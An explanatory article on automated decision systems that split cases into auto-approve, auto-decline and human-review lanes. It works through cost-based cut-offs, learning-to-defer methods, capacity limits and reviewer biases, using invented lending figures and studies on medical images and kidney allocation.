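# Automatic approval, automatic refusal and human review: how the size of the review lane affects errors and fairness

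## How does a three-lane decision system work?

A three-lane decision system uses software and staff to handle large numbers of applications. A statistical model scores each case. The system then automatically approves the safest cases and declines the riskiest. A person reviews the rest. These routes are usually called the auto-approve lane, the auto-decline lane and the review lane. The first two are the automatic lanes.

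Lenders, insurers and governments use some version of the three-lane system. US banks that automate lending aim for one of four results (auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve, recommended decline), and both kinds of recommendation generally go to staff, according to *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) describes insurance claims processing where routine claims proceed automatically and unusual ones go to a person. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model over requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and refers high-risk requests to an employee for a decision, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) lets software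 approve the eligibility part of routine visitor applications and sends the others to officers, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

The volume of cases largely explains the appeal. DWP provided 1.4 million of those advances, worth £0.8 billion in total, to new claimants in 2024–25, and nobody could read that many files closely.

### One application, from score to decision

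Suppose someone asks a bank for an unsecured loan of $6,000. The bank feeds the application form and the applicant's credit file into its scoring model, which returns a risk score of 30%. The risk score is an estimate of the probability that the bank ought to decline the case. For a loan, "ought to decline" means the borrower would not repay it. In a benefits or visa system, it means the person does not qualify under the rules.

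Commercial credit scores look different. FICO scores, the best known in the US, run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk. They rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments over the next 24 months, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a credit card manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, wrote in 2007 and still posts. A bank can turn a score into a probability by checking how often its past borrowers with that score fell seriously behind.

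The bank has also set two cut-offs, the scores that separate the three lanes. Say they are 5% and 80%. The system automatically approves anyone below 5% and refuses anyone above 80%, so this applicant, with a score of 30%, goes to the review lane. A bank sets its cut-offs according to what each kind of mistake costs and how many cases its reviewers can handle.

The score alone does not always determine the lane. Automated systems may also apply fixed rules, such as one that counts a bankruptcy separately from the score, according to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a companion chapter in the same manual. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the decision-software company Taktile, gave Mills the example of a rule that blocks approval if the customer's business is in a particular country. Some card issuers use two scores at once, commonly one from the application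 form and one from a credit bureau. They approve applicants who pass both cut-offs and refuse those who fail both. Applicants who pass only one are in what the FDIC calls a "gray area". To judge which of them are worth approving, a bank needs good records of past losses for each combination of scores.

In the review lane, an underwriter reads the $6,000 application, perhaps asks for payslips, and decides under the bank's written guidelines. Suppose the software recommended approval, but the underwriter declines the application after discovering that the employer on the form has shut down. A reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation is called an override. The FDIC calls it a low-side override when the reviewer approves someone who fell short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override when the reviewer declines someone who met them, generally because damaging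 information has come to light. The override rate is an ambiguous measure of how much the reviewers contribute.

Like many underwriters, the one in this story knew what the software had recommended. In the OCC's scheme, the case arrives labelled "recommended approve" or "recommended decline". PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that some banks now also let AI score business borrowers and draft the loan memos. Wehmeyer thinks reviewers should see more, including the information the software used and how it reached its conclusion, so that review does not become "a rubber stamp".

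Other organisations hide the score from the reviewer, which is known as blind review. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a DWP algorithm that gives benefit claimants a risk score. It reports that a caseworker reviews every case without seeing the score, and that caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. If they received only suspicious cases, they could infer much about a case's score just from receiving it. Canada's immigration officers are in roughly that position, since routine files never reach them for a full eligibility review. The department trains them not to treat the absence of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026).

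Canada's tools have no auto-decline lane, so only an officer can refuse a case. Such a system needs just one cut-off. It automatically approves cases that score below the cut-off and sends the rest to a person, however bad their scores.

### Review share, calibration and the kinds of error

The review share is the fraction of all cases that go to the review lane, and it varies a lot by product. According to the OCC, most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic because they rest mainly on past credit performance and some standards for income and loan amount, while secured loans usually get some manual review, for example of the collateral's value.

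Computer scientists tend to work with coverage, the fraction of cases that the model decides, rather than the review share. A review share of 30% is a coverage of 70%. The term is used in research on selective classification, where a model answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of coverage as the probability that the model's confidence in a case is at least the threshold.

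For yes-or-no questions, the confidence measure that Jones and colleagues mainly use is zero when the model's predicted probability is 50%, and it rises at the same rate in both directions. A single threshold therefore creates a middle zone that is symmetrical about 50%, say from 20% to 80%. A lender with two separate cut-offs can make this zone asymmetrical. With cut-offs of 5% and 80%, a borrower with a 10% predicted risk of default goes to a reviewer even though the model gives a high probability of repayment.

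This system depends on the score being calibrated. A score is calibrated if the lender should decline about 10% of the cases with a score of 10%, and likewise at every other value. In principle, a lender can check this by collecting past cases with a given score and counting how they turned out. The FDIC describes how skipping this check can hurt a bank. The bank lends to applicants whose scores indicate an acceptable risk, but the true risk turns out to be much higher, leaving the bank with a large number of bad accounts.

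A score can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a lender should decline 12% of its applicants. A model that gave every applicant a score of 12% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish between them. A useful score must also separate good cases from bad, with the good ones scoring close to 0% and the bad ones close to 100%. A model's scores can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still separate good cases from bad much better in one group than in the other.

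A lender can approve a case it ought to decline (a false approval) or decline a case it ought to approve (a false decline). The lender loses money on a false approval when the borrower stops paying. A false decline mostly harms the applicant, and it is much harder to spot because a bank seldom finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Wrong automatic approvals are always false approvals, and wrong automatic declines are always false declines, but human reviewers can make both errors.

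It also matters which cases go into the count. Automatic-lane error is the error rate among only the cases that the system decided by itself. Whole-system error is the error rate over all cases, with the reviewers' mistakes included. If r is the review share, then:

whole-system error = (1 − r) × automatic-lane error + r × reviewers' error

When people quote a single accuracy figure for a model that abstains, they usually mean its accuracy in the automatic lanes, which covers only the cases the model decides. Jones and colleagues measure accuracy this way, which suits their purpose, and mention that human experts could take the remaining cases. For questions about fairness, the accuracy of the whole system, including human review, is usually the more natural figure, because applicants have no reason to care which lane a wrong decision came from.

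### Ten thousand invented applications

The following example illustrates these definitions with invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A lender receives 10,000 loan applications, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The model sorts the applicants into five score bands, and its scores are calibrated in both groups.

| Risk score | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Cases the lender ought to decline | Reviewers' error rate |
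|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,250 | 900 | 6,150 | 123 | not specified |
| 10% | 1,650 | 750 | 2,400 | 240 | 4% |
| 30% | 400 | 230 | 630 | 189 | 20% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 180 | 20% |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 520 | 468 | not specified |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | |

The column of cases that the lender should decline follows from calibration. For example, 2% of 6,150 is 123, and 10% of 2,400 is 240. A real lender could not fill in this column because it cannot see what declined applicants would have done. The reviewers' error rates measure how often a person decides a case in each band wrongly. These rates are the same for both groups and do not separate false approvals from false declines.

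The groups are equally creditworthy, since the lender should decline 12% of each (960 of the 8,000 people in group A and 240 of the 2,000 in group B). But the score separates good cases from bad ones better in group A. Of the 960 bad cases in group A, 450 are in the 90% band, where the score comes close to identifying them, compared with only 18 of the 240 in group B. The difference is smaller for good cases, with 73% of group A's in the 2% band and 50% of group B's. A larger share of group B's applicants are in the middle of the scale, where the score is a weaker guide to who will repay.

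This can happen when people have thin files, meaning credit records with little in them. When a model has less information about someone, there is less basis for a score far from the average. Some files are too thin for a standard FICO score, and the FDIC notes that some lenders then use an alternative score based on other evidence, such as rent and utility payments, payday loans and the use of a checking account.

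With cut-offs of 5% and 80%, the system automatically approves the 2% band, automatically declines the 90% band, and sends the three bands between them to reviewers.

| Lane | Cases | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6,150 | 123 | 2.0% |
| Auto-decline | 520 | 52 | 10.0% |
| Both automatic lanes | 6,670 | 175 | 2.6% |
| Review | 3,330 | 282 | 8.5% |
| Whole system | 10,000 | 457 | 4.6% |

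The system sends 33.3% of all cases to review, including 28% of group A's cases and 54% of group B's. All 123 mistakes in the auto-approve lane are false approvals. Of the 520 people in the auto-decline lane, 90% would have defaulted and 10% would have repaid, so the lane makes 52 false declines. Reviewers make 282 mistakes. They wrongly decide 4% of the 2,400 cases in the 10% band (96 mistakes) and 20% of the 930 cases in the 30% and 60% bands (186 mistakes).

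The reviewers have a higher error rate than the software, 8.5% against 2.6%, but they get the hard cases. If the system had approved everyone in the 10% band, it would have been wrong in 10% of those cases, whereas the reviewers are wrong in 4%. The difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence of who is better at the job. A lender that published only the 2.6% would leave out 282 of its 457 mistakes.

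## How are the two cut-offs set, and what fixes the size of the review lane?

A lender can calculate its two cut-offs from the costs of a false approval, a false decline and a review. It can also start from the number of reviewers it employs, a maximum error rate it has promised, or records of which cases its reviewers handle well. The cost method is the oldest of these, and understanding it makes the others easier to follow.

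### The cost rule

Let F be the cost of a false approval, D the cost of a false decline, and R the cost of sending a case to a person. R includes the reviewer's time and the average cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Correct automatic decisions cost nothing. For an applicant with a risk score of p, the average cost of each option is:

- approve: pF, because the lender ought to decline this applicant with probability p
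- decline: (1 − p)D, because the lender ought to approve this applicant with probability 1 − p
- review: R

The lender picks the cheapest option. Approving is cheaper than reviewing when pF is less than R, which means that p is less than R/F. Declining is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − p)D is less than R, which means that p is greater than 1 − R/D. The rule is therefore:

approve if p < R/F; decline if p > 1 − R/D; otherwise review

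A review lane exists only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one, which requires R/F + R/D < 1, or equivalently R < FD/(F + D). If a review costs more than that, it is never the cheapest option, and the lender needs only one cut-off, at the score p = D/(F + D), where approving and declining cost the same.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published the general form of this rule in 1957. Chow was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, and wanted them to reject characters whose signal was too ambiguous. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. The 1957 version assigns a cost to every combination of true character and machine decision, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The sequel uses one cost for all errors.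 In a yes-or-no problem, that makes F equal to D, so the two cut-offs are equally far from 50%, and the lane disappears once a review costs more than half as much as an error.

Y. Y. Yao later made the three-way split the basis of a general theory of "three-way decisions". Yao's web page *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as tolerance levels for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, computed from the costs. In these terms, R/F is the largest chance of a false approval that the lender will accept without a review, and R/D is the largest chance of a false decline that it will accept without one.

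Suppose a false approval costs the invented lender $1,000 on average and a false decline costs it $400 in lost profit. The table gives the average cost of each automatic decision in the five score bands. A review is worthwhile in a band if R is below the smaller of that band's two costs.

| Risk score | Cases | Average cost of approving | Average cost of declining | Review is worthwhile if R is below |
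|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,150 | $20 | $392 | $20 |
| 10% | 2,400 | $100 | $360 | $100 |
| 30% | 630 | $300 | $280 | $280 |
| 60% | 300 | $600 | $160 | $160 |
| 90% | 520 | $900 | $40 | $40 |

If a review costs $60, the cut-offs are 6% and 85%, so the lender tolerates up to a 6% chance of a false approval and up to a 15% chance of a false decline. The lanes are the same as with the earlier cut-offs of 5% and 80%, because no applicant has a score between 5% and 6% or between 80% and 85%. The review share is still 33.3%.

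If a review costs $120, the cut-offs move to 12% and 70%. The 2,400 people in the 10% band now get automatic approval, and the review share falls to 9.3%. If a review costs more than about $286, the review lane disappears, leaving a single cut-off at 28.6%. The applicant for the $6,000 loan, whose risk score was 30%, would then get an automatic refusal, although declining is only $20 cheaper on average than approving.

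The review lane saves the lender a lot of money when reviews are cheap. With no reviews, the lender's decisions on the 10,000 applications would cost $608,200 on average. With reviews, the total, including the cost of the reviews, is $343,600 at $60 per review and $495,400 at $120.

Doubling the cost of a review cut the lane by almost three-quarters, mostly because so many applicants happen to score 10%. The costs determine the cut-offs, but the size of the lane also depends on how many cases fall between them. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, used algebra and simulations to study this in a system with a lower and an upper threshold. They found that the shape of the score distribution affects how much a given amount of human review achieves, and that beyond some point extra review adds little. Two lenders with identical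 costs can therefore have good reasons to send very different shares of applicants to review.

The choice of D is partly moral. The $400 covers the lender's lost profit but not the harm to the person wrongly refused. If the lender included that harm and set D at $1,000, its upper cut-off with $60 reviews would rise from 85% to 94%. The 520 people in the 90% band would then get a review instead of an automatic refusal, and the review share would be 38.5%.

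### A single cost of review is a simplification

The rule above is too simple because it uses the same R for every case. In the 30% and 60% bands, the invented lender's reviewers are wrong 20% of the time. Even if all those mistakes were false declines, the cheaper kind, they would cost an average of $80 per case, so the true R in those bands cannot be as low as $60.

Suppose instead that the reviewer's time costs $30 per case and the lender adds the expected cost of mistakes separately for each band. In the 10% band, where reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, R is between $46 and $70, depending on which kind of mistake they make. Automatic approval costs $100, so review is worthwhile. In the 30% band, R is between $110 and $230, still below the $280 cost of automatic refusal. In the 60% band, R has the same range, but automatic refusal costs only $160. Whether those 300 people should get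 a review depends on whether reviewers tend to approve too many of them or too few, which the lender can't tell from an overall error rate.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula for deciding which machine-read documents to accept automatically. In the formula, each document has its own expected loss if the system accepts it, its own loss remaining after a person checks it, and its own checking cost. The remaining loss covers reviewers' errors and ambiguities that nobody could resolve. The paper is theoretical and does not measure these quantities. The measurements it proposes include how often reviewers accept a machine error and how often they "correct" an output that was right.

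R also depends on how busy the reviewers are. When they are busy, one more case delays the others or takes time from a case that needed it more. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes this point about systems that hand cases to a limited number of experts. Reviewers' accuracy may also change with their workload, an effect that *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes in its model.

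### Starting from the number of reviewers

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and cannot hire more whenever the formula gives a larger review lane. They must therefore choose which cases to review. They usually rank cases by how uncertain the automatic decision is and send the most uncertain ones to review until the reviewers have no capacity left.

Chow's 1957 paper also derived the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate, as an alternative to minimising cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution. The first version sets a fixed cost for each rejected case. The second fixes the share of cases that the model must decide and minimises its errors on them. The third fixes a maximum error rate and has the model decide as many cases as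 possible. In all three, the solution is to compute the expected loss from the best automatic decision in each case and reject the case if that loss is above a threshold. The versions differ only in how the threshold is found.

Suppose the lender can review 2,000 of its 10,000 applications. It should rank them by the cost of the cheaper automatic decision, from highest to lowest. The 630 people in the 30% band come first, at $280 each, then the 300 in the 60% band, at $160 each. That leaves 1,070 places for the 2,400 people in the 10% band, who all have the same score. Franc and colleagues' solution breaks ties by a lottery that gives each tied case the same chance of review. Real scores have many more possible values, so exact ties matter less.

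The ranking depends on how the lender defines "uncertain". Ranking by closeness to 50% would put the 60% band ahead of the 30% band. Accounting for costs reverses the order, because the lender risks relatively little by declining people in the 60% band.

A fixed capacity also implies a range for R, the cost of a review. If the lender has staff for 930 reviews, it reviews the 60% band, where a review is worth up to $160, and leaves out the 10% band, where a review is worth up to $100. The lender is acting as if a review costs between $100 and $160. If a review costs only $60, the lender has too few reviewers. Reviewing the 2,400 cases in the 10% band would save up to $40 each, or $96,000 in total.

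The lender cannot wait for all 10,000 applications before ranking them, but it can use past applications to estimate which cut-offs would fill the review queue, then adjust them as cases arrive. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies a harder version of this problem, where the system has to learn which people or models are good at which cases while assigning them. Each person or model has a long-run limit on its share of the work, and the method uses a queue to enforce these limits.

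### Starting from a promised error rate

A lender might instead promise a regulator that no more than 3% of its automatic decisions will be wrong, then automate as many cases as that limit allows. When the invented lender reviews a third of its cases, 2.6% of its automatic decisions are wrong. It could move another 358 people from the 10% band to automatic approval before reaching 3%, which would cut the review share to 29.7%. A limit of 5% would let it automate the whole band and cut the review share below 10%, so a small change in the limit can greatly change the size of the review lane.

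These calculations assume that the scores are calibrated. Chow's 1970 paper showed that, if the probabilities are right, one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without identifying any errors. The calculated error rate will be wrong if the probabilities are wrong. Newer methods get a guarantee by testing the cut-offs on a calibration sample, which consists of past cases with known answers that the developers kept out of the model's training.

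*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses such a sample to test many pairs of cut-offs. The method limits two error rates at once. For a lender, these would be the share of bad applicants who are approved and the share of good applicants who are declined, counting only the people whom the system decides by itself. The method guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of calibration sample, both rates are within their limits for the whole population. The paper demonstrates it with a limit of 25% on both rates, using COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended.

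An average error rate such as 2.6% can hide a high rate of one kind of error. The invented lender's automatic lanes contain 591 people whom it ought to decline, and it approves 123 of them, or 21%, which would still satisfy a 25% limit. If the lender also automated the 10% band, that share would be 44%, even though fewer than 5% of all its automatic decisions would be wrong.

Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee. For each new case, it compares the possible answers with a calibration sample and keeps those that are not too unusual. The system approves if only "approve" remains, and a person decides if "approve" and "decline" both remain. The method can guarantee that the right answer is missing in no more than, say, 10% of cases on average. But that 10% is a share of all cases, and the right answer is never missing when both remain. If a third of cases go to review for that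 reason, all the errors are in the other two-thirds, and up to 15% of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

Guarantees of this sort usually depend on new cases resembling the calibration sample, so a recession or a new type of customer can undermine them. They also require the correct answer for each case in the sample, which lenders rarely have for people they declined. A guarantee about the automatic lanes does not limit the reviewers' mistakes.

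### Learning to defer

Ranking cases by uncertainty accounts for how likely the model is to be wrong, but not for how likely a reviewer is to be wrong. Consider an applicant with a risk score of 60% who has just arrived in the country and has almost no credit history. Automatic refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, so this case goes near the front of the queue. But suppose the reviewer sees the same nearly empty file, has nobody to phone, and would also be wrong 40% of the time. The review would then take up staff time without reducing errors. Another applicant has a score of 10%, and the only real doubt is whether the employer on the form exists. Automatic approval has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but one phone call would reduce that to perhaps 1%. If the lender has time for only one review, it should review the second applicant.

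Learning to defer is a family of methods for finding such cases. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with an approach in which "send to an expert" is one more answer that the model can give. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out the standard objective, which adds three quantities:

total loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + expert's loss on the cases it hands over + c × share handed over

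Here c is the cost of consulting the expert, not counting the expert's mistakes. The best policy for a given model is to hand over a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. This is the cost rule with a separate R for each case, equal to c plus the expert's expected loss on that case. If the expert's expected loss is the same for every case, the two rules are the same.

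*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared two ways of choosing which cases to send for human review, using medical images that doctors had graded. The first ranked the images by the model's own uncertainty and gave the doctors' time to the most uncertain ones. This beat both full automation and relying on doctors alone. The gains were larger with the second method, in which the researchers trained two additional models, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's, and ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable guide when an organisation knows nothing about its reviewers, but taking the reviewers' likely errors into account can improve results further.

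Some methods train the model and the routing rule together. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) notes that a model can match human experts on average and still do much worse on particular cases. If people will handle those cases, training can focus on the rest. The paper adds that the best routing also depends on how much the experts disagree about each case.

Joint training is often impractical because retraining a large model is expensive. Soen and colleagues keep the model fixed and learn only the routing rule. In outline, they reweight the data twice, once towards cases that the model handles well and once towards cases that the expert handles well. The rule sends a case to the expert if its first weight is low enough relative to its second. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and held up better when they corrupted the data. It also lets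 an organisation change the share of cases it hands over without retraining the rule, which is useful if the number of reviewers varies from week to week.

Learning to defer can also work with a fixed number of reviewers. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) allow a cap on the share of cases that go to the expert, and their framework can also impose fairness constraints. They proved that if the rule must treat identical cases identically, finding the best rule under such a cap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. The difficulty arises because the rule can't split a group of identical cases to fit the cap. It goes away if the rule may send identical cases to review with some probability, like the lottery in the 10% band.

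The main practical obstacle is a lack of data. To learn where reviewers do better than the model, an organisation needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and the correct answer. If it has only sent reviewers cases from the middle of the score range, it has no record of how they do on other cases.

### A real-data example: kidney allocation

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests a system with a deferral lane on records of donated kidneys in the United States. The organisation handling a deceased donor's kidney offers it to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, partly because kidneys deteriorate while the offers go on. The organisation can place a kidney faster by offering it out of sequence, but that is unfair to the patients it skips.

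The researchers trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 to moving an easy-to-place one out of it. The expected penalties are equal when the probability of early acceptance is two-thirds. Above that, the kidney should stay in sequence. A lender with no review lane sets its single cut-off by the same calculation.

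The system defers a kidney when the probability is too uncertain. Two sets of readable rules, one from a single decision tree and one from a simplified collection of trees, each give a 99% confidence interval for the probability. A set gives a recommendation only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. The system follows the recommendation if both sets give the same one, or if only one set gives a recommendation. It defers the kidney if neither set gives one or if the two recommendations conflict.

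The data covered 2016–2019 and 2023–2025, and the researchers held back 21,574 kidneys for the final test. The rules resolved 20,181 of them (93.5%) and deferred 1,393 (6.5%). Both sets of rules abstained on 1,043 of the deferred kidneys and disagreed on the other 350. Kidneys of middling quality were the most likely to be deferred. The design allows human experts to take the deferred cases, but in the study the researchers sent them to XGBoost, a more complex and less readable model, so the results don't show how well people would have handled them.

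This lane depends on how precisely the probability can be estimated from the data, whereas Chow's depends on a penalty for review. For kidneys with one combination of features, the tree's interval ran from 49.9% to 66.3%. The whole interval is below two-thirds, so the system would move these kidneys out of sequence, even though the chance that any one of them would have found an early taker is close to even. For another combination, the interval ran from 48.6% to 71.0%, which includes two-thirds, so the system deferred. With more data, the intervals would narrow and the lane would tend to shrink, but the outcome for each kidney might be as hard to predict as before.

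For 3,060 kidneys, the system acted on the recommendation of only one set of rules, and it mispredicted early acceptance for about four in ten of them. Some of those errors are deliberate, because its error weights favour moving a kidney even when early acceptance is slightly more likely than not. But XGBoost was also less accurate on these kidneys (about 65%) than on the deferred ones (70%), so the hardest cases to predict were largely outside the deferral lane.

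Pollack and colleagues then asked whether the rules made medical sense, since a rule learned from past decisions can repeat past mistakes. They had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 rules with published research and clinical guidance. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians for interpretation, and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned acute kidney injury, where the agent cited recent studies suggesting that kidneys with this injury can do well after a transplant. The researchers call the audit exploratory and say it needs a more extensive clinical review. If an organisation followed the agent's advice, 2,710 of the resolved kidneys would lose their automatic decision and 17,471 would keep it. The share of kidneys needing further review would rise from 6.5% to 19.0%.

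## What happens to errors when the review lane shrinks?

The invented lender makes more mistakes when it reviews fewer cases. Its whole-system error rises from 4.6% with the wide review lane ($60 per review) to 6.0% with the narrow one ($120 per review) and 9.8% with no review lane.

| Review lane | Review share | Automatic-lane error | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong decisions | Whole-system error |
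|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (6% to 85%) | 33.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 457 | 4.6% |
| Narrow (12% to 70%) | 9.3% | 4.6% | 20.0% | 601 | 6.0% |
| None | 0% | 9.8% | – | 976 | 9.8% |

The first increase comes entirely from the 10% band. Reviewers get 96 of its 2,400 cases wrong. Automatic approval gets 240 wrong, 144 more, because it approves everyone in the band who would default. The lender bears most of the cost of the extra errors, since all 240 are false approvals.

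Closing the lane completely adds another 375 mistakes, and this time applicants suffer most. The system now refuses all 930 people in the 30% and 60% bands, 561 of whom would have repaid. Reviewers would have made 186 mistakes on the same people. (Group B has a larger share of its applicants in the reviewed bands, so it bears more than its share of both increases.)

Part of the jump to 9.8% comes from the lender's costs, which lead it to refuse the 30% band even though 70% of those people would repay. A lender that only wanted to minimize the number of errors would approve that band, and its whole-system error without reviewers would be 7.2%.

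### Both lanes look worse after a cut

When the review lane shrinks, the reviewers' error rate rises from 8.5% to 20%, although no reviewer has become worse at any kind of case. The rate rises because the lender has moved their 2,400 easiest cases to the software. Those cases are harder than most of the ones the software already decides, so the error rate in the automatic lane also rises, from 2.6% to 4.6%.

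On the 930 cases still sent to review after the cut, the software would make three times as many mistakes as the reviewers. A manager can easily miss this by comparing the two lanes' error rates, which are 20% for the reviewers and 4.6% for the software, and wrongly conclude that the review lane should be cut again.

The lender should compare the software and the reviewers on the same cases. If it moves n cases from review to an automatic lane, then:

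change in wrong decisions = n × (model's error rate on those cases − reviewers' error rate on those cases)

Moving cases from human review to automatic decision reduces errors only if the model is wrong less often than the reviewers on those cases. In the 10% band, the model is wrong on 10% of the 2,400 cases and reviewers on 4%, so the move adds 144 mistakes. In the 60% band, the model is wrong on 40% of the 300 cases and reviewers on 20%, so it adds 60.

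By the same rule, a bigger review lane can also add errors. Automatic approval is wrong for 2% of the 6,150 people in the lowest band. If the lender reviewed all of them instead, and its reviewers were wrong 4% of the time, as they are in the 10% band, mistakes in the lowest band would double from 123 to 246 and whole-system error would rise from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Even if the reviewers were wrong only 1% of the time in that band, the lender would need 100 reviews to prevent one mistake. It needs about 17 in the 10% band and five in the 60% band. Whether a prevented mistake is worth 17 reviews depends on costs. If a review costs $120, the lender saves $48,000 by approving the 10% band automatically, even though it makes 144 more mistakes.

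### Does a reviewer's accuracy depend on the caseload?

These figures assume that reviewers' accuracy on a given case doesn't depend on what else is in their queue. Reviewers might do better with a short queue because they have more time for each case. But to cancel out the 144 extra mistakes, reviewers in the narrow lane would have to reduce their error rate from 20% to 4.5% on the lender's hardest cases. A much smaller change would eliminate the wide lane's advantage. Its heavier workload would only have to raise its reviewers' error rate from 8.5% to 12.8%, so the effects of caseload matter.

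The size of the lane also affects the mix of cases in it. The lender should decline 18% of the applicants in the wide lane and 40% of those in the narrow lane. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies how such mixes arise and how they affect people's judgement.

The first test compared three learning-to-defer methods for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed one. When people reviewed 10% of cases, the method that ranks cases by the model's uncertainty sent them 48.3% of the collapsed-lung cases. The method that also predicts human error sent 46%, and the one that trains the model and the routing rule together sent 38.1%.

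A model's confidence is often lowest on the kinds of case that were rarest in its training data, so a rare class can be heavily over-represented in the review lane, though it may still be a minority there. If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in the training images, they would make up about 12% to 15% of the cases in the review lane.

The imbalance can be much greater when the training data contain few examples of a class that is common in practice. Pesenti and colleagues took three other datasets, removed training examples of one class, and retrained the models. In a dataset of tweets, that class's share of the review queue rose from about half to about 90% with all three methods. In a set of galaxy photographs, it rose from about half to about 90% with two methods and to 67% with the third.

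#### An experiment with one-sided queues

The researchers then tested how a one-sided queue affects the person reviewing it. They recruited 300 people online and kept the results of 226, excluding anyone who had left the browser tab more than once. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, all from the set that one of the deferral methods had passed to people. One group saw equal numbers of each type, the second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. The researchers didn't tell participants the proportions or give them feedback on their answers.

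The balanced group got 75% of its answers right. The other two got 65% and 66%, with lower accuracy on the type they saw most. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group, but they got 86% of the rare non-smooth ones right. The group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy did not change over the session, so tiredness and practice are unlikely explanations.

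Psychologists have described two effects that could influence reviewers in such a queue, and they predict opposite results. One is the prevalence effect, a tendency to miss things that seldom appear, typically in no more than 10% of cases. Researchers have found it among airport security staff and in breast screening. Someone who rarely finds a weapon in a bag tends to decide too quickly that the next bag is safe. Reviewers with the same tendency would make more mistakes on the rare type of case.

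The test-taker's effect takes its name from multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "C" four times in a row starts to doubt the fifth "C", because exam answers are usually more mixed. The same doubt would produce more mistakes on the common type, as happened here. Judging from the accuracy figures, people in the mostly smooth group answered "smooth" about 57% of the time, although 90% of their galaxies were smooth. They would have given that answer about 67% of the time if they had judged each image as the balanced group did, so they seem to have spread their answers more evenly than the evidence justified.

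Pesenti and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in what people did after a run of identical answers. In both one-sided groups, the longer the run, the more likely a switch to the other answer was to be wrong. This support is weaker than it may appear, because long runs mostly consist of the common answer. A switch after a long run is therefore usually to the rare answer, which is usually wrong when 90% of the images are of the common type. Some of the pattern would appear even if runs had no effect on anyone's thinking. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

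The experiment favours the test-taker's effect for untrained people who don't know what mix to expect. An underwriter who has worked on the same queue for a year probably knows that most of its applicants are good. That mix would no longer be a surprise, so the prevalence effect, which researchers have found in trained staff, might be the bigger danger. As a remedy for newcomers, Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling them that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed.

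#### Telling reviewers why they have the case

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know that the software passed them a case because it was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. The system sent only about 1% of images to the review lane, which would reduce the human work from about 300 hours a month to about three.

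The researchers showed 198 people 80 of these difficult images each. Some images came with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the deferral note. The researchers suspect the note made people concentrate harder, because it implied that the image was difficult.

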